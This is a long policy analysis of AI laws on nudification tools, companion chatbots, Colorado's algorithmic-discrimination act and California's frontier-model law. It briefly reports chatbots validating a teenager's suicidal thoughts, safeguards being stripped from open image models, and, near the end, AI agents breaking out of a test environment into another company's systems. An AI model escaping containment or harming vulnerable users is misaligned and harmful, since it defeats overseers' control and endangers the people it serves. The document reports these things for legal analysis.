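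The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a teenager who uses a nudification tool on a classmate's photograph at home does not break the rule on deployers. Other European law only partly fills the gap. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) quotes a directive, due to take effect in 2027, that will make it a crime to produce such material and *subsequently* make it accessible to the public. Neither the Act nor the directive covers someone who makes a fake for personal use and keeps it, though a member state's own law may. South Korea's 2020 offence left the same gap.

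The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists safeguards that include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and pictures, and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, these are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. That standard is softer than "reliably prevent", the phrase in the operative text. A filter that stopped 99 per cent of a million attempts would still let 10,000 fakes through. The company could say that it had sufficiently reduced the risk, but a victim could fairly say that the system did not reliably prevent fakes.

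### What critics still doubt

In March, while the text was still a draft, Seck and Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe argued that no technical measure can prevent every forbidden image, so the law needed to explain what would be enough. They also said providers should have to document their safeguards in a way that outsiders could test. The final text gives more detail than either draft, and the list in its preamble helps, but it sets no error rate and requires no published test.

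They also worried about consent. A tool meant for intimate images is lawful if the people shown agree, so its provider must collect proof of consent and, according to the preamble, should do so by reliable means. Identity checks also create privacy risks, especially for sex workers, who have lawful reasons to use such tools and much to lose if the tool's customer list leaks.

Their strongest point was that many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis and would not necessarily fall under the ban. Legislators had over three months to respond, and they confirmed the omission in the preamble, which excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts. It gives apps for trying on clothes as an example of a product the ban should not cover. It does count exposed buttocks and female breasts as intimate, so its definition is slightly broader than the American list.

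The ban therefore misses much of the conduct that prompted it. This omission was deliberate, unlike the similar gap in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. There is a reasonable case for it, since a swimwear shop's fitting tool and a harasser's request can produce the same picture, and software cannot easily tell whose body it is or whether she agreed. But a rule based on consent could have distinguished the two uses. X's rule of 14 January, which stops Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, is stricter on this point than the later law.

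Makers of open models had a different fear, that they would be liable for other people's misuse. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued in April that providers should not be liable when third parties misuse or jailbreak their systems, as long as the providers take proper precautions and the systems do not explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. The final text protects a provider with adequate safeguards, but the provider is expected to foresee some circumvention and to correct reported misuse.

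### Three products compared

The tests give different answers for three kinds of product.

| | Purpose test | Capability test | Safeguards test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use undressing app | Banned, unless it disguises itself as something else | Banned | Banned, unless it verifies consent |
| General image model | Usually allowed | Banned, however well guarded | Allowed only with adequate safeguards |
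| Open model fine-tuned by a third party | Bans the fine-tuned version and leaves the original alone | Bans both | Bans the fine-tuned version; the original depends on how easily its safeguards come off |

Undressing apps are the easy case. All three tests cover them, and the British and European texts both do so based on the app's purpose. The British wording works better against disguised apps because it depends on what a reasonable person would think the purpose is, whereas the EU defines a system's intended purpose mainly by what its provider says in instructions and advertising. A European site that called itself a fashion tool might avoid the purpose rule, but it would then have to show safeguards that it does not have.

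For general image models, only the safeguards test separates careful companies from careless ones. Tennessee's wording would cover neither, while a capability test would penalize both and so give companies no reason to be careful. Under the EU rule, a provider that launches a picture editor without filters is in breach from the first day if the abuse was foreseeable, and after January 2026 no provider could plausibly claim it wasn't. The British offence would probably not cover that provider, which is why ministers wanted the extra power. The drawback of the safeguards test is that any filter strict enough to stop most fakes will also refuse ordinary users some medical pictures, artistic nudes and beach photographs.

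An open model is a harder case because control passes from one person to another. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download them. Suppose a hobbyist retrains such a model on nude photographs and uploads the result to a sharing site. Section 99 covers the hobbyist for adapting and supplying the model, and it also covers a hobbyist who adapts a model for use as such a generator but never shares it. The EU rule covers the uploaded version if uploading it counts as placing it on the market, but not a version the hobbyist keeps at home. The sharing site has a defence under British law until it knows what it is hosting. Someone who only downloads the finished file commits no offence under section 99, though making a picture with it would be an offence under the 2025 Act.

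In Europe, whether the original developer complies depends on the phrase "without requiring significant technical modification", which the regulation does not define. Retraining a model on thousands of new pictures is surely significant. Deleting a filter that runs as a separate step after the picture is made may take a single change to the code, and looks insignificant. The common method of training a small add-on file from a handful of photographs falls in between, since it takes some skill the first time and almost none once somebody has written a program to do it. As tools improve, fewer modifications will therefore count as significant, and a model that complied at release may stop complying without any change to it.

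The developer of an open model also cannot easily correct misuse. A company that runs its model on its own servers can update a filter overnight, but a developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. The preamble accounts for this by allowing regulators to consider how a provider released its system, and it explicitly mentions open-source releases. That is sensible, but it could also let developers avoid the duty to correct misuse by publishing the weights. A better rule would judge an open model mainly by what its developer did before release, such as removing nude images from the training data, because the developer loses control of the model once it is released.

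### Whether existing law was enough

Seck and Maier argue that Europe already had a law that covered Grok on X, the Digital Services Act. It requires platforms to remove illegal content once they know of it, and the largest platforms to assess the risks of a major new feature before launch. Anyone honestly assessing the risks of a public picture editor would have foreseen what happened, and Seck and Maier think it more than likely that X breached the duty to assess risks. The Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its documents on Grok and opened an investigation that month. On this view, Europe lacked a quick decision under the law it already had.

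Lord Davies made a broader version of the argument about the British bill, telling the Lords that the country has an enormous amount of criminal law and that much of it "is not effectively enforced". The unused creation offence and the slow Ofcom case both support him. If the government had brought its 2025 offence into force on time, it could have prosecuted the people who prompted Grok for nudes from the first day.

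The argument holds for X but not for most other suppliers. The Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines, so, as Seck and Maier accept, it does not cover an undressing site that returns a picture to the customer. In Britain, Ofcom could not act against xAI because of limits in the Online Safety Act. Both the EU and Britain needed a ban on supplying the tools, however regulators used their existing powers.

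The new bans still depend on the same kind of enforcement. The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole charge of AI systems built into the largest platforms, and of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Grok meets both descriptions. National authorities are responsible for most undressing apps. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework to enforce the ban, The Brussels Times reported. The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification websites still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but every version of the wording was sure to cover these single-purpose sites.

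## California's companion chatbot bills after teenage suicides

A ban on nudification tools can judge a product by its purpose, its capabilities or its supplier's safeguards. California legislators faced a similar choice over chatbots that teenagers treat as friends, and in September 2025 they passed two bills. SB 243 requires notices and a plan for responding to suicidal users. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October.

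### Two deaths, two kinds of chatbot

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. His mother sued the app's maker that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family.

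Legislators introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the bill at first responded only to the Setzer case. The Raine lawsuit came about two weeks before the final votes and involved a different kind of product. Character.AI offers companions, whereas ChatGPT is a general assistant that millions of people use for homework and office work. A definition written for companion products then had to cover general assistants as well.

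### What SB 243 requires

The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in a human-like way and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human traits and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes:

- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity, internal research or technical help;
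- video game bots that keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants that do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in California. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it is not one. The operator must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The chatbot may not engage with users unless the operator has such a protocol.

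Three further duties apply only when the operator *knows* that a user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the user is talking to AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against certain sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, notes that the law provides no civil penalties.

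The rule on sexual content fits the Setzer case badly. It covers "visual material" of sexually explicit conduct and direct statements that the minor should engage in such conduct. The Setzer lawsuit alleged sexualised conversations, and a role-play in words alone could avoid both parts of the rule. The rule also requires the operator to know that the user is a minor, and an operator that never asks users their age may not know this.

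The protocol duty covers the central harm in both cases, but it sets no standard for how well a protocol must work. According to the findings in AB 1064, a chatbot's safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations. An operator whose protocol failed on the two-hundredth message could still argue that it had maintained one.

From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. A rise in referrals could mean more distress, better detection or a more sensitive trigger. The law also tells operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't name any. It limits what the report can contain, and the measurements are excluded.

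SB 243 is modest partly because of lobbying. TechNet, a technology trade group, later recalled that early versions required outside audits, which legislators removed after industry objected. Newsday reported that OpenAI praised the final law, while James Steyer, who heads the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger". *SB 243 (Padilla)*, a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an earlier version, also lists an opponent from outside the industry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

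### What AB 1064 would have banned

AB 1064 began as a much broader bill. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that the original would also have banned social scoring systems and some facial recognition for children. By September it dealt only with companion chatbots, and the bill's author had replaced its definition with one based on a New York law passed earlier that year.

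Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), a companion chatbot simulates a sustained human-like relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

An operator could not offer such a chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was not foreseeably capable of any of six kinds of behaviour:

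- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or wishes above factual accuracy or the child's safety;
- optimising engagement at the expense of the other safeguards.

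The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation without showing that any child had been hurt. Children who suffered actual harm could have sued for damages, including punitive damages. Until 2027 the ban would have applied only if the operator actually knew that a user was a child. After that, the operator would have had to reasonably determine that the user was not a child.

### Why a developer could not easily pass the test

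Newsom wrote in his veto message, reprinted in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), that the restrictions might unintentionally lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He called the conduct the bill targeted "abhorrent" and promised a new bill the next year.

The difficulty is that a language model chooses its words by probability, so safety training makes a harmful reply less likely but not impossible. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day with minors and encourages disordered eating in one out of ten million. It will do so about three times a month. The developer can predict this, so the chatbot is foreseeably capable of it, however good the safeguards are. Careful testing could even hurt a developer, because a measured failure rate is proof that the failure was foreseeable.

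Testing cannot prove that a chatbot will never fail, and a failure could have led to severe penalties. The violation was making the chatbot available to a child, so a court might have counted each child as a separate violation. On that count, a company with 100,000 teenage users would have owed $2.5 billion, at $25,000 per violation.

Some of the harms also depend on facts the chatbot lacks. Industry opponents pointed out that ordinary weight-loss advice could encourage an eating disorder the user had never mentioned. They also asked what "factual accuracy" would require when a seven-year-old asks about Santa Claus. NetChoice (2025), a trade group, argued that the accuracy provision invited a First Amendment challenge and that many companies would stop making products for children.

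Supporters had a reasonable answer to part of this. Common Sense Media reported that the chatbots it tested, including Meta AI and Character.AI, easily produced sexual content and dangerous advice. Those failures were not rare, and the worst products would probably have reached court first. Product liability law also uses foreseeability, but courts there usually weigh a foreseeable risk against a product's benefits and the cost of a safer design, and AB 1064 left out that weighing. A rule requiring reasonable measures would have covered the products that failed Common Sense Media's tests without condemning every other one.

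Those who predicted a total ban nonetheless overlooked an easy way to comply. A chatbot counted as a companion only if it had all three features, so a company could have switched off memory for users under 18 and kept offering them the rest. CCIA (2025), a computer industry association that led the campaign for a veto, conceded in a letter that most chatbots would meet the memory condition unless a company configured them to retain no context. It also objected to the phrase "intended to be used" by a child, which does not appear in the final bill's operative text.

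Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign. That may explain the veto, but the test would have been a problem even without the lobbying.

### Both definitions applied to three products

| | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant with memory | Probably covered | Covered only if it asks unprompted emotional questions |
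| Video game character | Covered if it can sustain a relationship and be drawn off the subject of the game | Covered only if it has all three features |
| Customer-service bot | Excluded if used only for that | Excluded if used solely for that |

SB 243's exclusion does not help the operator of a general assistant with memory, because the assistant can sustain a relationship and people use it for far more than productivity. Two lawyers, Eichen and Leong (2026), conclude in *Adam's Law* that SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, even if nobody designed them for companionship. TechNet reads the definition the same way.

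It is less clear whether AB 1064 would have covered the Raine case, although its findings cite the case by name. Legislative staff said the bill's definition covered the version of ChatGPT that Raine had used. But the definition refers to unprompted emotional questions, and when a user mentions a bad day and an assistant asks how he feels, the question is arguably a response to what he wrote. That part of the definition suits an app that messages a lonely user first. OpenAI could have argued that ChatGPT did not do this, and if the argument had succeeded, the bill would have missed one of the two cases its findings describe.

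SB 243 has a separate capability test for game characters, which excludes a bot only if it cannot discuss the listed topics or hold a conversation unrelated to the game. A shopkeeper with scripted lines easily qualifies, but one built on a general language model may not, since a determined player can usually get it to talk about something else. Even without the exclusion, the law applies only to bots that meet its main definition, so a character that forgets the player after each session is probably not covered. AB 1064 had no exclusion for games, but few game characters would have had all three features.

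Both bills exclude bots used only for customer service. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned about a hotel's virtual concierge designed to be so likeable that guests keep chatting and perhaps book a longer stay. If it remembers returning guests and talks about their lives, the hotel may have unintentionally built a companion chatbot. Under SB 243, the hotel would mainly need a notice and a crisis protocol, a small burden. Under AB 1064, it would have had to stop the bot from talking to teenagers or remove one of the three features.

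### The first year of SB 243

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. Outsiders cannot yet measure compliance because the first reports are not due until 2027. Several companies had already made larger changes than the law required. OpenAI announced that parents could link their accounts to their teenagers' and receive alerts if a child seemed in acute distress. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared it would lead to a ban on minors using chatbots, and about two weeks later Character.AI announced its own ban on users under 18. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) attributes the companies' changes to lawsuits and public concern.

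Before the Setzer case settled, the judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence and let the case proceed as a product liability claim, which does not depend on either bill.

In early December 2026, a California mother sued Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the maker of the sexual chatbot PolyBuzz. *Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Maker* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges negligence and product liability and cites the state's new chatbot law. *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured* (Barmann, 2026) reports the mother's claim that her nine-year-old daughter found the app through a YouTube advertisement and could use it without seeing any age restriction.

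The allegations expose both gaps in SB 243's protection of minors. The maker can argue that it did not know the user was a child because it never checked the user's age, and that explicit text is not "visual material". If the claim under SB 243 extends to Google, the court will also have to decide whether Google made the platform "available". No court appears to have interpreted the law yet.

### Adam's Law

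Common Sense Media and OpenAI, which were on opposite sides in 2025, jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots early in 2026. Other child-safety groups objected to its loopholes and to OpenAI's part in writing it, and the two sponsors halted the measure. Legislators then used its framework for SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law, named after Adam Raine, passed its last vote 39 to 0, just over a year after his parents' lawsuit became public.

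*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) keeps SB 243's definition but replaces its duties toward known minors. Operators must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, so not knowing a user's age is no longer a defence. For children, memory and push notifications are off by default, and conversations are limited to one hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds can continue old conversations if the operator doesn't use those conversations to build a profile.

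Instead of AB 1064's test, the law requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a list of chatbot behaviours, including encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child and discouraging the child from confiding in an adult. This resembles the EU's safeguards test for image tools. A company can comply even if its chatbot occasionally does one of these things. The provision on romantic interest covers the conversations in the Setzer case that SB 243 probably missed.

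When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the law lets the operator choose between notifying a linked parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026), an early report, described a stronger rule under which operators must alert parents. Under the actual rule, parents in the Raines' position might hear nothing until after serious harm, when a separate duty to notify them applies. Telling a parent can endanger a child, which is a reason to leave operators some discretion, but the law already has an exception for that danger.

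Industry won some changes to the bill. The June draft banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, defined as those that validate a user to keep them engaged, and trade groups called the definition subjective. The final law instead bans "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This is no easier to measure, and it covers less because a chatbot can reinforce a despairing belief without flattering the user.

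TechNet's strongest complaint concerned the definition of a companion chatbot. A broad definition was workable in SB 243 because the bill's duties were light, but Adam's Law attaches time limits, risk assessments and audits to the same wording. A 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork would face the same two-hour limit as a child talking to an AI boyfriend. Child-safety groups had the opposite worry. The Children's Advocacy Institute wanted the law to follow a newer New York bill built on AB 1064, and a teachers' union asked for a clear ban on simulating friendship or affection. Such a ban would have applied the strictest rule to the risky behaviour instead of to every product capable of it. The scope of such definitions is now disputed in other states too. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are seeking wording that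 exempts some of their main products.

Adam's Law also contains a timing mistake that a careful reader could have caught before the vote. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors on 1 January 2027, when it takes effect, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. For six months, neither law will require chatbot operators to remind children to take breaks or to keep sexual material away from them. The general notice and crisis protocol requirements will remain in force.

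The first audits are due by 2029, and operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Revenue is easy to check but a poor guide to danger, since a small app that sells sexual role-play may put a child at more risk than a large company's homework assistant.

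## Colorado's AI Act, a hurried law without a scandal

California legislators wrote their chatbot bills with the deaths of two teenagers in mind, but no such case prompted Colorado's SB 24-205, the first broad state AI law in the United States. Colorado legislators passed it in 28 days in the spring of 2024 and replaced it two years later, before anyone had enforced it. If haste alone produces misspecified laws, its original text should contain evidence of that.

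### Twenty-eight days and the drafting before them

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader, introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, according to Colorado Capitol Watch's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Senate passed it on 3 May and the House on 8 May, according to Workforce Bulletin, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, called the process "rushed" in a letter quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024) and complained that the industry had little chance to test the text.

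The bill's text came from earlier work by a bipartisan group of about 30 state lawmakers organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. Rodriguez and a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, had planned identical bills as a model for other states. Shortly before Colorado's final votes, Connecticut's governor threatened to veto Maroney's version. According to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, Rodriguez pressed on alone, although the Polis administration wanted a task force instead of a law.

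Governor Polis signed the Act "with reservations" and asked legislators to improve it before its duties began on 1 February 2026. He had told reporters that the date left ample time for changes. The long lead time made it easier to approve a text that even he thought unfinished. Within four weeks of the signing, the governor, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor published a letter promising to revise the Act (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024).

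### What the Act required

The Act aimed to stop software from discriminating in important decisions about people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a "consequential decision" as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or terms for, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. European law also has a high-risk category, but defines it mainly by a list of uses.

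The act defined a "substantial factor" as anything generated by an AI system that assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. Any AI-generated prediction, recommendation or other content about a person also counted if it was used as a basis for the decision. The definition did not require the factor to have a large influence, so a score that might tip one borderline case was "substantial".

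The Act defined "algorithmic discrimination" as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavoured people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait, and it did not require proof of intent. It required developers, who make or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, the businesses that use high-risk systems, to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. A company that followed the Act's detailed rules was presumed to have used reasonable care, but the attorney general, who alone could enforce the Act, could rebut that presumption.

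### A bought résumé-ranking tool

Suppose a Denver manufacturer with 200 employees buys software that ranks job applicants. The company receives 400 applications for one job, and a recruiter reads only the 30 that the software ranks highest. This was a central case for the Act, and the definitions clearly covered it because the ranking determined which applications the recruiter read.

| | Vendor (developer) | Manufacturer (deployer) |
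|---|---|---|
| Before use | Reasonable care over intended and contracted uses; documents on training data, known limits and bias testing | Reasonable care over foreseeable risks; a risk management programme; an impact assessment |
| Before the decision | No duty to applicants | Notice that it uses the tool, with a plain description |
| After a rejection | No duty to applicants | Reasons, the tool's part in them, the data used; a chance to correct errors and to appeal |
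| Later | An up-to-date public summary of its systems and risks | A yearly assessment and a yearly check for discrimination |
| On discovering discrimination | Report to the attorney general and known customers within 90 days | Report to the attorney general within 90 days |

To fill one post, an employer would have had to give each of 399 rejected applicants a statement of reasons and a chance to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The trade association objected that people could appeal simply because a decision went against them. It was right, but the drafters allowed this because a rejected applicant can rarely tell whether discrimination was the cause.

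The act placed its duties on parties that could mostly comply. The manufacturer could not see inside the software, but the vendor had to give it the information needed for an assessment, which had to cover only what the manufacturer reasonably knew or could obtain. However, the vendor could withhold trade secrets, which might include the features that caused the bias.

The duty to report discrimination was harder to apply. If the manufacturer noticed that the tool placed women in the top 30 half as often as men, it might remain unclear whether the impact was "unlawful" until a court ruled, because US employment law can allow a neutral practice with unequal results if it is job-related and necessary to the business. Yet the manufacturer had 90 days to report it from the day it "discovered" the discrimination.

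The Act let deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees skip the risk programme, the assessments and the website statement if they met several conditions. One was that the system "continues learning" from data other than the deployer's own. The drafters presumably meant that *if* the system kept learning, it should not learn from the deployer's data. Read literally, the condition would have denied the exemption to a 30-person firm using an ordinary tool that never changed after purchase.

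The Act also listed 18 kinds of technology that were not high-risk, including calculators, spell-checkers, spreadsheets and certain chatbots, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. But that was already the test for a high-risk system, so the list excluded nothing that the main definition covered. A firm whose recruiter asked a chatbot to compare candidates, for example, could not rely on the list.

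A careful reader could have found each of these faults before the vote. They are in peripheral parts of the Act, and the résumé tool shows that its main provisions could be applied. No court ruled on the wording, so it is unclear how much trouble it would have caused.

### From delay to replacement

A state task force of legislators, industry representatives and consumer advocates reviewed the Act through January 2025. It recommended revising several definitions, including "consequential decision", "substantial factor" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado's AI Task Force Proposes Updates to State's AI Law* (2025). Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report* described industry and public interest groups as opposed camps that agreed on little. The 2025 session ended without a deal. A special session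 that August only postponed the Act's start to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that criticised the Act as "excessive State regulation" and told agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six claims under the First Amendment and the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses. The US Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the Act violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

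On 27 April a magistrate judge barred enforcement of the act until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. xAI, the Justice Department and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had jointly requested the pause (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)).

Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. Both chambers passed it by large majorities within twelve days, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Its framework came from a proposal that Polis's working group of technology, business, labour and legal representatives had released in March, so the main concessions probably predate the lawsuit. The National Law Review suggests that the lawsuit influenced the bill's narrower approach, at least in part, and it may have hurried the vote. The executive order came earlier and could have shaped those concessions.

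### Faulty drafting or opposition to the policy

Critics of the 2024 Act often presented objections to its aims as complaints about unclear wording. Polis and colleagues, for example, committed in their letter to "making clear" that the right of appeal meant an appeal to the attorney general. The Act plainly gave rejected applicants an appeal to the company, so this would have removed a right rather than clarified it. Their plans to wait for complaints instead of requiring disclosure, and to focus on developers instead of small deployers, were also policy changes.

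| Objection | Who raised it | Kind | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Substantial factor" covers minor uses | Task force, among the definitions to revise | Drafting | New test of "material influence" |
| The exclusion list excludes nothing | Apparent from the text | Drafting | Most listed tools now excluded outright |
| The definition of AI could describe all software | Technology association; Polis and colleagues | Partly drafting | Replaced by a definition of automated decision-making technology |
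| Assessments and notices cost too much | Business groups | Policy | Assessments dropped, notices simplified |
| States should not each write their own rules | Polis; business groups | Policy | Colorado still has its own law |
| Companies should not have to prevent unintentional disparities | Justice Department | Policy and constitutional | Duty of care dropped |
| Enforcement is too weak | Consumer advocates | Policy | Still the attorney general alone |

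The definition of AI was broad, but the complaint about it was weaker than it sounded because nearly all the duties applied only to high-risk systems. Who was covered therefore depended mostly on the term "substantial factor." In December 2024, the software trade group BSA (2024) proposed tying the high-risk category to whether a system was intended to make a consequential decision. That would have given companies a clearer test, but a drafting fix like this can also change policy, since the vendor of a résumé tool could have argued that its software only advises and the recruiter decides.

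Consumer advocates also objected to the Act. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, criticised its weak enforcement, its small business exemption and its protection of trade secrets. He accepted it as about the best he could hope for, because he thought it originated in model legislation written by a human resources software company. Workday, which makes such software, told The Colorado Sun that it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and elsewhere but not in Colorado. The attorney general's office, which would enforce the Act, had also testified in 2024 that the bill might contain too few safeguards, so it and the governor wanted opposite changes.

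Opposition to the policy explains more of the Act's fate than its drafting faults do. Legislators could have corrected the small-employer condition and the exclusion list in a page of amendments, but the two sides disagreed for two years over whether companies should have to look for bias before anyone complained. The lack of a scandal probably prolonged that dispute. Businesses could oppose a law about hiring software with little political risk, whereas a vote against a law on fake nudes of schoolgirls is hard to defend.

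### The replacement's own wording

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the yearly assessments. It covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be a more than trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring. The bill no longer covers legal services.

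From 1 January 2027, the manufacturer can meet its first duty with a prominent link on its job page. It must still send each of the 399 rejected applicants a plain explanation within 30 days, including the tool's role. It must also offer review by a trained person with authority to change the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If an applicant sues under existing discrimination law, the court divides fault between the vendor and the manufacturer. A 30-person firm has the same duties because the new law has no exemption based on size (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

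The new test is narrower than the old one but can be harder to check from outside. The 2024 text covered tools that could change the result, while the new one covers only tools that did. If the recruiter reads all 400 applications and glances at the scores, the manufacturer can claim that the scores changed nothing and send no explanation, and an applicant would have no way to know whether that was true.

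Some old faults reappeared in new provisions. A "consequential decision" now excludes routine academic processes "that do not materially influence a consequential decision", so the definition is circular. The legislature also brought a few provisions into force immediately so that the attorney general could prepare rules. One of them is a paragraph about joining parties to a lawsuit, while the paragraph before it, which authorises rules on "materially influence", does not take effect until January. The drafters probably cited the wrong paragraph. The mistake gives a challenger an argument against rules adopted before then, though the rules on notices and human review are authorised separately.

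The repeal of the 2024 Act also does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and no clause in the new law suspends the old duties before then. Read literally, the new law therefore left the old duties to apply from 30 June, although KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reported that the bill pushed the start date back from June. Because of the court order, the duties that have applied on paper since then have had little practical effect.

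These errors occurred despite months of negotiation, although the legislature itself again worked in a hurry. Reactions to the policy were warmer than in 2024. Both the technology association and a coalition of labour and consumer groups welcomed the bill, and Rodriguez said that "everybody lost and everybody won". Representative Javier Mabrey, a Democrat who voted for it, told KUNC that it did "nowhere near enough" and wanted people to be able to sue companies themselves.

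The new law leaves the attorney general to resolve its main uncertainty. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that his August draft rules offered a low and a high threshold for a "non-de minimis factor". By October the draft contained a presumption about when a tool has material influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked him to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months to comply, because the attorney general's promise to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations" does not bind him. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. The April court order also covers the replacement law, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that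 enforcement was still suspended.

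## California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face incident

Colorado passed its AI law in 28 days without pressure from a scandal. California had no scandal either when it passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but its drafters had more time, a vetoed bill to learn from and a report by an expert working group. The Act took effect on 1 January 2026. That July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, and the Act probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released in 2026 used less training compute than the Act's threshold for coverage.

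### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, the bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models and required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation.

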